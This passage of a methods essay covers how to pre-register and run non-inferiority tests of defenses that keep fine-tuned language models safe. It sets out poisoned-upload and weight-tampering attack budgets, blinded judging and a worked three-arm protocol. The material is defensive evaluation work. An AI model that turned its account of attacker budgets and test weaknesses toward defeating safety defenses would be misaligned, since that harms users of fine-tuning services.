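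Fixing a margin in advance prevents a team from fitting it to the results, but doesn't show that the margin is reasonable. Losing two points of accuracy may be trivial for sorting customer messages but serious for a medical test. Hong and colleagues say the margin should come from knowledge of the application, so that differences smaller than the margin have no practical importance. A team that used Brom's 2-point margin for its defense's harmful score would still have to explain why two extra harmful answers per 100 are acceptable.

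A margin chosen after seeing the results provides much weaker evidence. Suppose a new defense is 3 points worse than its rival and the interval extends to 6.6. A team that then adopts a margin of 7 can call the defense non-inferior, but if the interval had extended to 9.5, it could have done the same with a margin of 10. The defense could hardly have failed this test, so passing it is very little evidence of non-inferiority. The interval is still informative, so the team should report it without claiming non-inferiority and let readers compare it with their own margins.

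### Is any margin acceptable for catastrophic misuse?

A non-inferiority test with a margin of zero is a superiority test, which a defense exactly as safe as the current one would pass only 2.5% of the time. Insisting on no additional risk therefore means rejecting nearly all equally safe defenses, even for harmful answers that could help someone kill large numbers of people, for example with a biological weapon.

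Medical trials can use non-inferiority margins even when the outcome is death. The reteplase trial had to rule out an increase in mortality of 1.05 percentage points, or about ten extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The FDA asks for stricter margins when failure is irreversible, but doesn't prohibit them.

A margin can even reduce total harm if it makes a cheaper defense available. Suppose the comparator in the invented case is so expensive that only 40% of services use it, while the rest have no defense. The average harmful score across services is then 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 40 = 30%. If 80% of services instead used a cheaper defense with a harmful score of 20%, and the rest had none, the average would fall to 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 24%, even though the cheaper defense is 5 points worse than the comparator.

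This argument works for ordinary harms, where the total number of harmful answers matters. It is much weaker for catastrophic misuse, because a determined attacker can choose the least protected service and keep trying. The comparison with medicine also fails, because a heart patient who accepts a slightly less effective drug may benefit from its other advantages, while the victims of an attack don't benefit from the provider's savings on computing.

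A margin that looks small can be large compared with the risk. If the comparator gives usable help in 0.1% of attempts, a margin of 1 percentage point allows the new defense to do so in 1.1%, eleven times as often. A margin that keeps half of M1, the comparator's effect, would be even looser. If the undefended model helped in 40% of attempts, that margin would be about 20 points.

Non-inferiority also means little when the comparator provides almost no protection. In TamperBench, CRL lowered the most harmful result against open weights by only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. With any margin above 0.01, an undefended model would count as non-inferior to CRL.

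For these requests, an absolute ceiling makes more sense than a margin relative to the comparator. A provider could require the upper confidence limit for the rate of usable catastrophic answers to stay below 0.1%, whatever the comparator achieves. This ceiling would apply in addition to the ordinary non-inferiority test, so that better accuracy, lower cost or fewer minor harms couldn't compensate for exceeding it. Showing that a defense meets the ceiling takes about 3,000 independent answers if none are harmful, and more if the answers come from only a few training runs. An attacker with the weights could still find a failure that the test missed.

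## Registering the plan before the results are known

A margin or primary endpoint restrains a team only if the team chose it before seeing the results, and readers of the finished paper usually can't tell when the team chose it. Registration lets them check, because the team deposits its plan with a third party that records the date.

### Registration, analysis plans and registered reports

A clinical trial's registration is a short public entry stating the trial's purpose, design, eligibility rules, and primary and secondary outcomes. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, opened in 2000, and since 2005 an international committee of medical editors has required registration for publication. The trial's protocol describes the methods in more detail, and its statistical analysis plan sets out the calculations, including which patients to include, how to handle missing data, and which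 test decides the main question.

Unlike these documents, a registered report commits a journal to publishing the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) describes the process. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses and methods before running any experiments, and the journal accepts or rejects the study based only on these. If it accepts the study, it publishes the result whether positive or negative. Reviewers can also object to a weak comparator while there is still time to replace it. The drawback is that the team must wait for the review before starting its experiments.

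### Heart-disease trials before and after registration

Trials of heart treatments became much less likely to find a benefit at about the time registration began. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

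Registration could have caused the drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly. If those 12 don't include the two successful trials, 14 of the 25 (56%) could have reported a success by choosing the outcome afterward, which is almost the same as the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the drop, and they considered other explanations. Routine heart care had improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Tougher comparators don't explain the drop, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

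Their tables give another reason for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials started before 2000, when the registry didn't yet exist. These trials registered after they began but before publication, so registration can't have fixed their outcomes from the start.

The outcomes being measured had also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Most of the later trials counted deaths, heart attacks and other events. This change explains only part of the drop, because among trials that counted events, successes still fell from about 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

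Registration probably contributed, but so much else changed that a before-and-after comparison cannot measure its effect. A machine-learning conference could get better evidence by asking a randomly chosen half of the teams in a competition to register their plans, then comparing the two halves.

### Outcomes that change after registration

Registration achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the paper. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared the two for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. They took the plan from the protocol if a pre-trial version was publicly available, and otherwise from the registry entry. They counted a change from the plan as correctly reported if the paper disclosed it.

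| | Planned | Reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | 97 | 74 (76%) |
| Secondary outcomes | 818 | 450 (55%) |

The papers also reported 365 new outcomes without identifying them as unplanned. In all, 58 of the 67 trials had at least one discrepancy. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter.

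Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but their papers reported an average of 2.9 and 4.1 undeclared new ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued more convincingly that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor choices and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". But the reporting rules allow researchers to change an outcome as long as they disclose the change. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes after their study began and disclosed both.

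The figure of 58 trials may overstate the problem, because a trial was counted even if it left out only one secondary outcome. Only 13 trials left out a primary outcome altogether. Goldacre and colleagues didn't judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. They cite a review of 27 earlier studies, in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. Eight of those studies examined the direction of the changes and found that they favored significant results in half the trials.

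Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, which is more than most peer reviewers can spare. Checking a test of defenses could be much quicker if the team writes its plan as a configuration file that the test code reads. A short script can then list every planned model, task and measure missing from the results. Readers of the defense papers with missing datasets or changed measures would then know whether those omissions and changes departed from the team's plan.

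Many registry entries for non-inferiority trials leave out the margin. Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, found that only 8 of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015 gave a margin at registration, as did 30 of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023. In the older group, 94% of the published articles stated a margin, but without a registered margin, readers could not tell when the researchers had chosen it.

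This doesn't mean that researchers often widen their margins after seeing the data. In the five trials that gave a margin both at registration and in the article, the two were identical, and many others may have fixed theirs in a protocol that Reinaud and colleagues didn't examine. They recommend a compulsory field for the margin on the registration form. A form for defense studies should have one too, with space to justify the number.

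### What trial reports have to disclose

The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the latest version of a checklist for reports of randomized trials. Many of its 30 items carry over easily to defenses. The last three rows show the additions from an extension for non-inferiority trials, as summarized in *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*.

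| What a trial report has to include | Counterpart in a paper on defenses |
|---|---|
| Registry, entry number and date | Link to the dated plan |
| Where to find the protocol and statistical analysis plan | Link to the full plan and analysis code |
| Important changes after the start, with reasons | Models, tasks or judges that the team added or dropped |
| How and when each outcome was measured and summarized | Judge, prompts, checkpoint and method of averaging |
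| Who counts in each analysis, and how missing data were handled | Treatment of broken models and crashed runs |
| Which additional analyses were planned | The same |
| The margin and how the researchers chose it | The same |
| How closely patients, treatments and outcomes match the comparator's earlier trials | How closely the model, data and attack match earlier tests in which the rival worked |
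| Whether the confidence interval is one-sided or two-sided | The same |

The row about earlier trials would be especially useful for defenses. A team that tested Booster on a new model with different safety data would have to report those changes next to its result, and readers could then judge whether a failure was due to Booster or to the changes.

CONSORT covers reporting, not design, so a badly designed trial can satisfy every item. Journals also differ in how strictly they apply it. A Cochrane review of 50 evaluations found more complete reporting on 25 of 27 items in journals that endorse CONSORT, though this doesn't prove endorsement was the cause. The *New England Journal of Medicine* was on CONSORT's list of endorsing journals but told Goldacre and colleagues that it had never required authors to comply.

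### Attempts in machine learning

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted workshops on pre-registration in 2020 and 2021. Reviewers accepted papers before the experiments were run, so the format was technically that of registered reports. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that such initiatives attracted few submissions compared with the main conferences, and that AI venues don't require pre-registration. They also cite a survey in which researchers who had pre-registered their work reported more stress and longer projects but still recommended the practice.

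Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, propose a version of preregistration that doesn't need reviewers. Researchers fill in one form before training and another before the final test. The first covers the question, the data, the measures of success and the baselines. The second records the finished model, any earlier contact with the test data and any changes to the first form. Existing services such as AsPredicted can date both forms and keep them private until the researchers are ready to publish, so rivals can't copy the idea before then.

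Hofman and colleagues tried the forms with six PhD students. In a 90-minute session that included an interview, each student built a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students found it hard to commit to details such as how to fill in missing answers. One later decided that a different method would have been better but kept to the plan. When the researchers asked the students what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six described going back to the test data in ways that could bias the final score. This shows that even people trained in machine learning don't always follow the rule against reusing test data. The study had no control group, so it can't show that the forms reduce bias.

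A 2026 paper deals with experiments that treat language models somewhat like human subjects. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust until they get the result they want. They fall into seven groups:

- The model, including its version, sampling settings and computing budget.
- Its surroundings, such as memory and tools.
- The prompt, from its wording to the order of the instructions.
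- The experiment, including the tasks and the number of samples.
- The processing of answers, such as what to do with refusals and failed responses.
- The analysis, including the outcome, the statistical test and the rules for excluding data.
- The report, where researchers can omit models or pilot studies, or present an accidental finding as a prediction.

To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned beforehand to pull an estimate toward it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of nine models, three system prompts, three distances between anchor and answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Some combinations showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. Part of this spread may reflect real differences between the models.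 But a researcher who tried many combinations and reported only a few could have supported almost any conclusion.

Researchers testing defenses have similar freedom. With three models, four tasks, three poison ratios, two judges and two rules for broken models, a team can choose among 144 versions of its main result. Vaccaro's list covers little about training and nothing about attacks, so a list for defenses would need to add the amount of safety data, the tuning budget for each arm, the training seeds and the attacker's budget.

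### What to register and what to leave open

The two forms that Hofman and colleagues propose fit a defense study well, because tuning separates its planning from its final test.

| Stage | What the team registers | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | Question, rivals, models, tasks and poison ratios; primary endpoint and judge; margin and reasons; number of runs; treatment of broken models; tuning budget and ranges | The settings of every method |
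| After tuning, before the final test | Final code and settings for every arm; analysis code; changes to the first plan; any earlier contact with the test prompts | Secondary analyses, if the team labels them as exploratory |
| After the final test | Any departures from the plan | Extra attacks, other tasks and explanations of the results |

The first plan can't name the best settings, because nobody knows them yet. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the tuning algorithm or the selection rule instead. For a defense study, that means registering the number of trials per method and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.

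The plan can also include decisions that depend on pilot results. Vaccaro allows this if the researchers write down the rule beforehand. A defense team might register that it will raise the poison ratio from 10% to 20% if the undefended model's harmful score in the pilot is below 20%. This rule would protect the study's assay sensitivity without letting the team choose whichever ratio suits its method.

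Publishing harmful test prompts early would let people train on them, so the team can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt file instead. The hash is a short string calculated from the file, and changing even one letter of the file would change the hash. When the team later releases the prompts or shows them to a trusted reviewer, anyone with the file can use the hash to confirm that it is the one the team registered.

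### The objection that development is exploratory

Inventing a defense involves trying ideas, finding out why they fail and changing them. A plan that forbade this would prevent most progress. Bell and Kampman say that even in psychology, researchers disagree about whether pre-registration suits the development of computational methods.

The objection is sound for method development but not for the paper's final claim. A team can spend months changing its method without registering anything, then freeze the code and register a final test. One student in the trial by Hofman and colleagues worried that the registration forms would have ruled out an earlier project, then realized that the project had been exploratory and didn't need them.

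One drawback of freezing is that the registered result applies only to the frozen version, even if the team discovers an improvement during the final test. The team can still publish the improved version, but to make the same claim for it, it needs another test with new seeds and preferably new prompts. With small models, that may take only a few days, whereas a drug company in the same position might need years.

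A failed final test is harder to accept when a conference deadline is close. Even if the plan was registered, others will learn of the failure only if the team publishes or someone finds the plan. A registered report solves this problem because the journal has already agreed to publish, but few teams would want to delay a new method while reviewers assess the plan. Registered reports seem better suited to comparisons of existing defenses, where the result matters whichever method wins and no one is rushing to announce a new method.

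### The objection that teams can run the experiment first

A dishonest team could run its whole study in secret, wait for a good result and then register the plan that produced it. This is a greater danger here than in medicine, where it's difficult to hide a trial with hundreds of patients. Suppose a new defense is exactly as much worse than its rival as the margin allows. It has a 2.5% chance of passing one study. If the team secretly runs 20 studies, the chance that at least one passes is

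1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%.

With three arms per study, 11 runs per arm and an hour per run, all 20 studies would take 660 hours, or about four weeks on one graphics processor.

Vaccaro would require researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried, and to confirm that they haven't started collecting data. A dishonest team could still lie, but lying is riskier than staying silent because a colleague or a computing log could expose it. Filling in the form also helps honest teams remember attempts they might otherwise forget to count.

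A team testing a defense can agree to take its training seeds from a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as the next national lottery draw, a protection that isn't available in medicine. The team then has to train new models after registering, so it can't reuse lucky results from secret runs. A defense at the margin again has a 2.5% chance of passing, however many secret runs came before.

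New seeds don't help if the team used its rehearsals to find conditions that really favor its method. If Booster fails on one model out of six, the team can register a comparison on only that model and win with any seed. To prevent this, the team could register all six models and let the same lottery number choose two for the main test. An outside group could also choose the models and keep the test prompts secret, as organizers of machine-learning competitions do with the correct answers.

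Registration and independent reruns catch different problems, so a field that has the resources for both should use both. Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that registration helps when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Others can simply repeat such a cheap experiment, especially if its code is public, but a repetition tests only what the paper describes. Qi and colleagues reran RepNoise and found that it depended on the order of the training data, yet no rerun of the published tests could have revealed a task that the inventors had tried and left out.

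### The objection that a fixed attack list can be studied

Registering every attack in advance makes the test predictable. A developer who knows the list can build a defense that stops those attacks and little else. The defense may then pass an honest, well-documented test but fail when someone changes the attack. TAR's failure against LoRA shows how much changing the attack can matter.

How serious this is depends on the threat. For a fine-tuning service, a team can register the poison ratio and the type of harmful data but withhold the examples. For accidental damage, no opponent adapts to the plan, so a fixed list of harmless datasets works well, provided the developers didn't tune on it.

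Attackers who hold the weights are hard to anticipate, so the plan should set their budget rather than their methods. Besides the usual limits on training and harmful examples, it could specify how many hours the attackers may work, what access they have to the defense's code, and how useful the model must remain after the attack. Once the developers have frozen every defense, the attackers design any attacks they like within the budget, and the registered judge scores the results. The attackers log every attempt so that nobody can quietly extend the budget for one defense.

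Experimenters cannot fully control attackers' effort or skill. Attackers may work harder on a defense they expect to break, and experience with the first defense makes them better at attacking the second. Assigning the defenses in random order to several teams would reduce both problems. Hiding which defense is which would not work, because attackers have to understand a defense to exploit its weaknesses. An older defense is also at a disadvantage, since attackers may have studied it for years before the comparison began.

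Attackers differ in skill, which adds uncertainty that more training runs can't remove. Suppose two teams each attack both defenses, and the new defense comes out 4 points worse with one team and 8 points worse with the other. The average is 6 points worse, but if the conclusion is to cover other teams, the 95% interval runs from about −19 to 31. Two teams are far too few for a non-inferiority claim about attackers in general. The study could still report how the defenses did against these two teams if it limits its conclusion to them.

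In a practical design, the team would register both the equal automatic search, which supplies the non-inferiority result, and the open attack, which tests whether the winning defense withstands people trying to break it. If the defense fails the open attack, the team should withdraw any claim that it protects against attacks with that budget.

Registering a plan doesn't fix a poor choice of measure or comparator. A team could register refusal keywords as its primary endpoint and an untuned Booster as its comparator, follow the plan perfectly, and still learn very little. Hofman and colleagues warn that readers may take registration itself as a sign of quality, so reviewers have to judge the plan as well as check that the team followed it.

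## A worked protocol for comparing two defenses

Suppose a fine-tuning service uses an effective defense that takes a lot of computing, and is considering one that takes less. It would like to switch if its customers' models stay about as safe and do their jobs as well. Doctors ask similar questions about lighter treatments. The CAP-IT trial, which *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) uses as a reference point, tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia. The difference in the primary outcome was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The lighter treatment passed because this interval stayed within the trial's margin of 8 percentage points.

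### The plan

The study has three arms: ordinary fine-tuning with tuned settings, the current defense, and the new one. Each arm fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 1,000 school mathematics problems. In the poisoned condition, harmful examples replace 100 of the 1,000. With ten seeds for each combination, the final test takes

3 arms × 2 models × 2 data conditions × 10 seeds = 120 training runs.

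Before that, each arm gets 40 tuning trials per model, or 240 in all. The service can't tell which uploads are poisoned, so it must use the same settings for both kinds. The testers therefore try 20 groups of settings per arm and model, each once on harmless data and once on poisoned data. They always try the recommended settings first. The tuning data come from a different task, such as database queries.

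Tuning the learning rates can change the result of such a test. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for training small models to recognize unsafe prompts. They used 15 seeds per arm and fixed a margin of 2 points in advance. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning was 2.1 points more accurate, but the 90% interval, from 1.2 to 3.0, crossed the margin, so the test was inconclusive. When they chose both learning rates by the same search and repeated the test, LoRA was 0.4 points more accurate, and the whole interval lay within the margin. Tuning also cut the standard deviation across LoRA's seeds from 2.0 points to 0.65.

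The testers register this plan before tuning:

| Part | Plan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The new defense's harmful score is less than 5 points above the current defense's, on both poisoned and harmless data | A good result on one kind of upload can't make up for a bad result on the other |
| Primary endpoint | Share of 440 unseen harmful prompts that get a usable answer, averaged over the two models | Gibberish doesn't count as harmful |
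| Margin | 5 points | The service accepts at most 50 extra harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests |
| Check of the test itself | On poisoned data, the current defense beats ordinary fine-tuning by more than 5 points, even at the low end of the interval | Otherwise a useless defense could pass |
| Utility condition | On harmless data, the new defense loses less than 2 points of accuracy and refuses less than 2 points more ordinary requests than the current one | Honest customers shouldn't pay for the saving |
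| Saving | At least 20% fewer GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) per job | A smaller saving wouldn't justify the switch |
| Failed runs | Repeat crashed runs with the same seed. Give a broken model the undefended model's harmful score, but keep its own accuracy | A crash is an accident, but a ruined model may be the defense's doing |
| Analysis | 95% t intervals for differences between averages, with each trained model as one data point | Answers from one model share the same training noise |
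| Stopping rule | Stop after tuning if no setting of the new defense is accurate enough. Otherwise finish all 120 runs and add none | Extra seeds after a near miss would give a bad defense a second chance |

With the cautious noise estimate of 3.9 points, the interval for the difference in harmful score extends about 2.5 points on each side. A new defense exactly as safe as the current one would pass about 98% of the time on each kind of data, and about 95% of the time on both.

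A stricter plan would require a pass for each model separately. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which tests whether a form of preference training reduces a model's accuracy, takes this approach by requiring every task, and at least seven of the eight seeds individually, to stay within 5 points. In this protocol, requiring a pass in all four combinations of model and data would cut an equally safe defense's chance of passing to about 35%. The protocol therefore tests the average and reports each model's result next to it.

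The rule for failed runs needs an exact definition of "broken", such as accuracy below half the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Excluding a run can change the sign of a result. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) used three seeds, and its plan allowed no exclusions, but dropping one seed in a later check changed a difference of −7.3 points to +1.6.

AlgoPerf, a contest between methods of training neural networks, handles failures differently. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) counted a run that missed its accuracy target as infinitely slow and took the median of five repeats. About 21% of the combinations of method and task in the main contest never reached the target. A median suits a contest about speed, but it would ignore two ruined models out of five, and a fine-tuning service is responsible to the customers who receive those models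 too.

### Who does what

Neither the service nor the inventors should run the test, because the service wants to save money and the inventors want their method to win. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on tampering defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. Outside testers found that the best defenses resist several hundred steps.

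The inventors of each defense supply their code, recommended settings and sensible ranges for those settings, then freeze all three. After that, the independent testers fix only errors that stop the code from running, and log each fix. The result applies to this code and not to the idea behind it. For example, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning method in AlgoPerf's 2026 round reached its targets on a different set of tasks when it ran in another software framework. The runner-up was in effect the standard method AdamW with well-chosen settings, which is a good reason to tune the arm without a defense.

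Machine-learning contests have used this division of labor for years. In the PhysioNet challenges on medical data, entrants submit code and the organizers run it on hospital records the entrants have never seen. *The Future AI in Healthcare* (2020) reports that scores fall by an average of about 5% on the final data. *Winning solutions and post-challenge analyses of the ChaLearn AutoDL challenge 2019* (2022) describes a contest that ran entrants' code without human intervention, under the same time and memory limits for everyone. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes something similar for language models, with frozen entries, secret tasks and full publication afterward.

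The testers train all 120 models before they open the test prompts. They can borrow a procedure from *FLMNet* (2026), a paper on predicting ad clicks. Its team first commits to a list of every model, with a checksum for each file, and to the rule for deciding the winner. A program then rejects any model that has changed or has already been tested. Alderete and colleagues took a useful precaution by assigning runs to machines by seed and not by arm, so a faulty machine couldn't affect only one method.

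A judge model then grades the 52,800 answers that the 120 models give to the harmful prompts. A script first replaces the name of each arm with a random code and shuffles the answers, so the judge receives only a request, an answer and the rubric. Vaccaro's registration template calls for the judge's exact version and instructions, and the testers keep both fixed throughout.

People label 600 of the answers, 100 from each arm in each data condition, to find out whether the judge makes more mistakes with one defense than another. The labelers aren't told which arm an answer came from either, but they may recognize a defense by its style, such as always refusing in the same words. The testers can ask them to guess the arm for each answer. If the labelers are right much more often than one time in three, the blinding has failed.

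*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) shows that blinded judging is practical, with 1,885 comparisons between methods of generating materials. Nobody looked at the results until all the votes were in, and checks found that the rater's choices didn't drift over time or favor one side of the screen. In *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026), human experts ranked research proposals that were shown in random order, without the names of the methods that produced them.

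In the 120 runs, the testers use the same 100 secret harmful examples against every arm. Afterward, outside attackers try to build stronger attacks, but they can choose only the data. They get 20 working hours and ten uploads against each arm, on one model and in random order, with at most 100 harmful examples per upload. These 30 extra runs don't enter the averages, but if the attackers defeat the new defense, the service can't claim that the defense protects against attacks with that budget.

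### What the study costs

Published computing times for fine-tuning models of about 7 billion parameters vary widely. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) reports fine-tuning on 2,500 examples in 62 seconds on four H200 GPUs, or about four GPU-minutes. A typical LoRA run in *PEFT-Arena* (2026) takes about 100 GPU-hours, including the tests. The 240 tuning runs and 120 final runs would take about 25 GPU-hours at the first rate and 36,000 at the second.

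*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports the GPU time that several defenses took on the same hardware. The Q-realign method repairs safety while compressing the fine-tuned model's weights. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model took 14.5 GPU-hours on older A6000 processors. Q-realign added 1.4 GPU-hours, Lisa 2.2, and Panacea 33.8.

Suppose the service uses Panacea and is considering Q-realign. Each arm has 80 tuning runs and 40 final runs, so the study takes about

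120 × (14.5 + 48.3 + 15.9) ≈ 9,400 GPU-hours.

Switching would save 32.4 GPU-hours per job, which would make up for the compute used in the study after about 290 jobs. If the service uses Lisa, switching saves only 0.8 GPU-hours per job, or 5%. It would then take about 7,000 jobs to make up for the study, and the new defense would fail the 20% condition anyway. The service can find this out from a few timed runs and skip the study.

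### Four possible results

The figures below are invented. Harmful scores are for poisoned data and accuracy is for harmless data, both averaged over the two models. In all four cases, the new defense stays within the safety margin on harmless data, uses 40% fewer GPU-hours than the current defense, and refuses ordinary requests no more often.

| Result | Harmful score: no defense, current, new (%) | New minus current, in points (95% interval) | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
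|---|---|---|---|
| Non-inferior and more useful | 52, 14, 15 | +1.0 (−1.5 to 3.5) | +1.5 (0.2 to 2.8) |
| Non-inferior but less useful | 52, 14, 14.5 | +0.5 (−2.0 to 3.0) | −4.0 (−5.3 to −2.7) |
| Inconclusive | 52, 14, 17 | +3.0 (−1.1 to 7.1) | +0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) |
| No safety loss to prevent | 6, 5, 5.5 | +0.5 (−0.5 to 1.5) | 0.0 (−1.3 to 1.3) |

If the new defense is non-inferior and more useful, the service can switch. Brom calls this kind of result a clean efficiency gain, meaning that the method is non-inferior and uses less of some resource, without demonstrably increasing the use of any other resource or any error rate. The service still can't say the two defenses are equally safe, because the new one could be up to 3.5 points worse. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests reporting intervals for both the saving and the difference in performance.

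The claim covers only mathematics jobs of this length on these two models, with up to this much poison. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) similarly says that its non-inferiority result doesn't cover longer training runs or larger models.

The service should also check the results for each model separately before switching. An average of +1 could come from a new defense that is 3 points safer on Llama and 5 points less safe on Qwen. The interval for Qwen alone would run from about 1 to 9 points worse, and the service would have good reason to keep the current defense on Qwen.

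In the second case, the new defense passes the safety test but fails the utility condition, since even the favorable end of the interval is a loss of 2.7 points. A paper may claim non-inferior safety at a lower cost, as long as it reports the lost accuracy alongside that claim. Brom would call this a trade-off. The service shouldn't switch, and it can't decide now that 4 points are acceptable. Another service, whose customers care more about price, could use the same results with its own limit.

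In the inconclusive case, the new defense's results had a standard deviation of 8 points between seeds, where the plan had assumed 3.9. The new defense might be anywhere from a point safer than the current one to 7 points less safe. *Credit Without Ground Truth* preregistered the word "inconclusive" for such results and ruled out "no difference". The data do exclude a loss of more than 7.1 points, but *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) points out that a bound taken from the data isn't a finding of equivalence.

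The service keeps its current defense and may plan a larger study with new seeds. An 80% chance of passing would require about 13 seeds per model and arm if the two defenses are truly equal, and about 78 if the new one is truly 3 points worse. In the second case, a service might reasonably give up.

In the last case, the study fails the check, so it can't show that the new defense protects anything. The new defense passes because it is at most 1.5 points worse than the current one. But ordinary fine-tuning is only 1 point worse than the current defense, with an interval from 0 to 2, so having no defense would pass too.

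The service can still learn from the tuning records. If ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced safety at its default settings, better settings solved the problem, and the service may not need either defense for such uploads. If the default settings didn't reduce safety either, the attack was too weak, and the testers should register a new study with more poisoned data.

In Tan and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a harmful score of 3.1% after harmless training on Alpaca without a defense, and between 0.8% and 2.5% with the five defenses they tested. With a non-inferiority margin of 5 points, all five defenses would count as non-inferior to each other, and so would using no defense. When 5% of the data was harmful, the score rose to 40.4% without a defense and ranged from 7.9% to 36.7% with the defenses.

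If fine-tuning on harmless data causes no safety loss, that is good news for customers, so the plan applies its check only to poisoned data. A weak attack is harder to fix after the experiment has run. *TARE* (2026), a study of defenses against hidden triggers in training data, registered a prediction about five poison rates, but another of its rules voided the models at the two lowest rates and made the prediction untestable.

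### A version for a small laboratory

A laboratory that can't afford 360 runs has to give up either breadth or precision. Both smaller plans in this table keep all three arms, give each arm ten tuning trials, and test only poisoned data:

| | Full plan | One model, 10 seeds | One model, 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning runs | 240 | 30 | 30 |
| Final runs | 120 | 30 | 15 |
| Typical interval for the difference, in points | ±2.5 | ±3.7 | ±5.7 |
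| Chance that an equally safe defense passes on poisoned data | 98% | 77% | 43% |

Keeping ten seeds and choosing a smaller model is usually better than running fewer seeds on a larger one. Alderete and colleagues ran 15 seeds per arm in their main test, using models with only 400 million parameters. Two laboratories can swap their frozen methods and test each other's, which gives some independence without a paid team. Blinding a judge model takes only a short script.

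The plan with one model and ten seeds can still show non-inferiority at 5 points, but it no longer supports these claims:

- The new defense works on other models, especially larger ones.
- It does no harm to honest customers, whose uploads the study never tested.
- It withstands attackers who adapt to it, unless the laboratory can find some.

With five seeds, the laboratory usually can't show non-inferiority either. Widening the margin to 9 points would raise the chance of passing from 43% to about 89%, but a small budget doesn't justify accepting 9 extra harmful answers per 100. The laboratory can still detect differences of about 8 points between two arms, so it can probably show that a good defense beats no defense. When comparing the two defenses, it should report the estimate and the interval without a verdict. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based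 cardiovascular screening* (2026) treats its five repeated runs this way, because five are too few for a meaningful test there.

Five seeds can be enough when training noise is small. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used five seeds per arm and a margin of only 1.5 points, and reached a clear result because its 90% intervals extended no more than 0.8 points on each side. A laboratory that wants to rely on five seeds needs to pilot both defenses first.

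Using only three seeds is harder to justify. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues recommend cutting AlgoPerf's repeats from five to three, which would reduce computation by 40%. But they rank many methods across many tasks, while a small laboratory choosing between two defenses relies on a single comparison. *Credit Without Ground Truth* used three seeds and a margin of 3 points, and all six of its planned comparisons were inconclusive.
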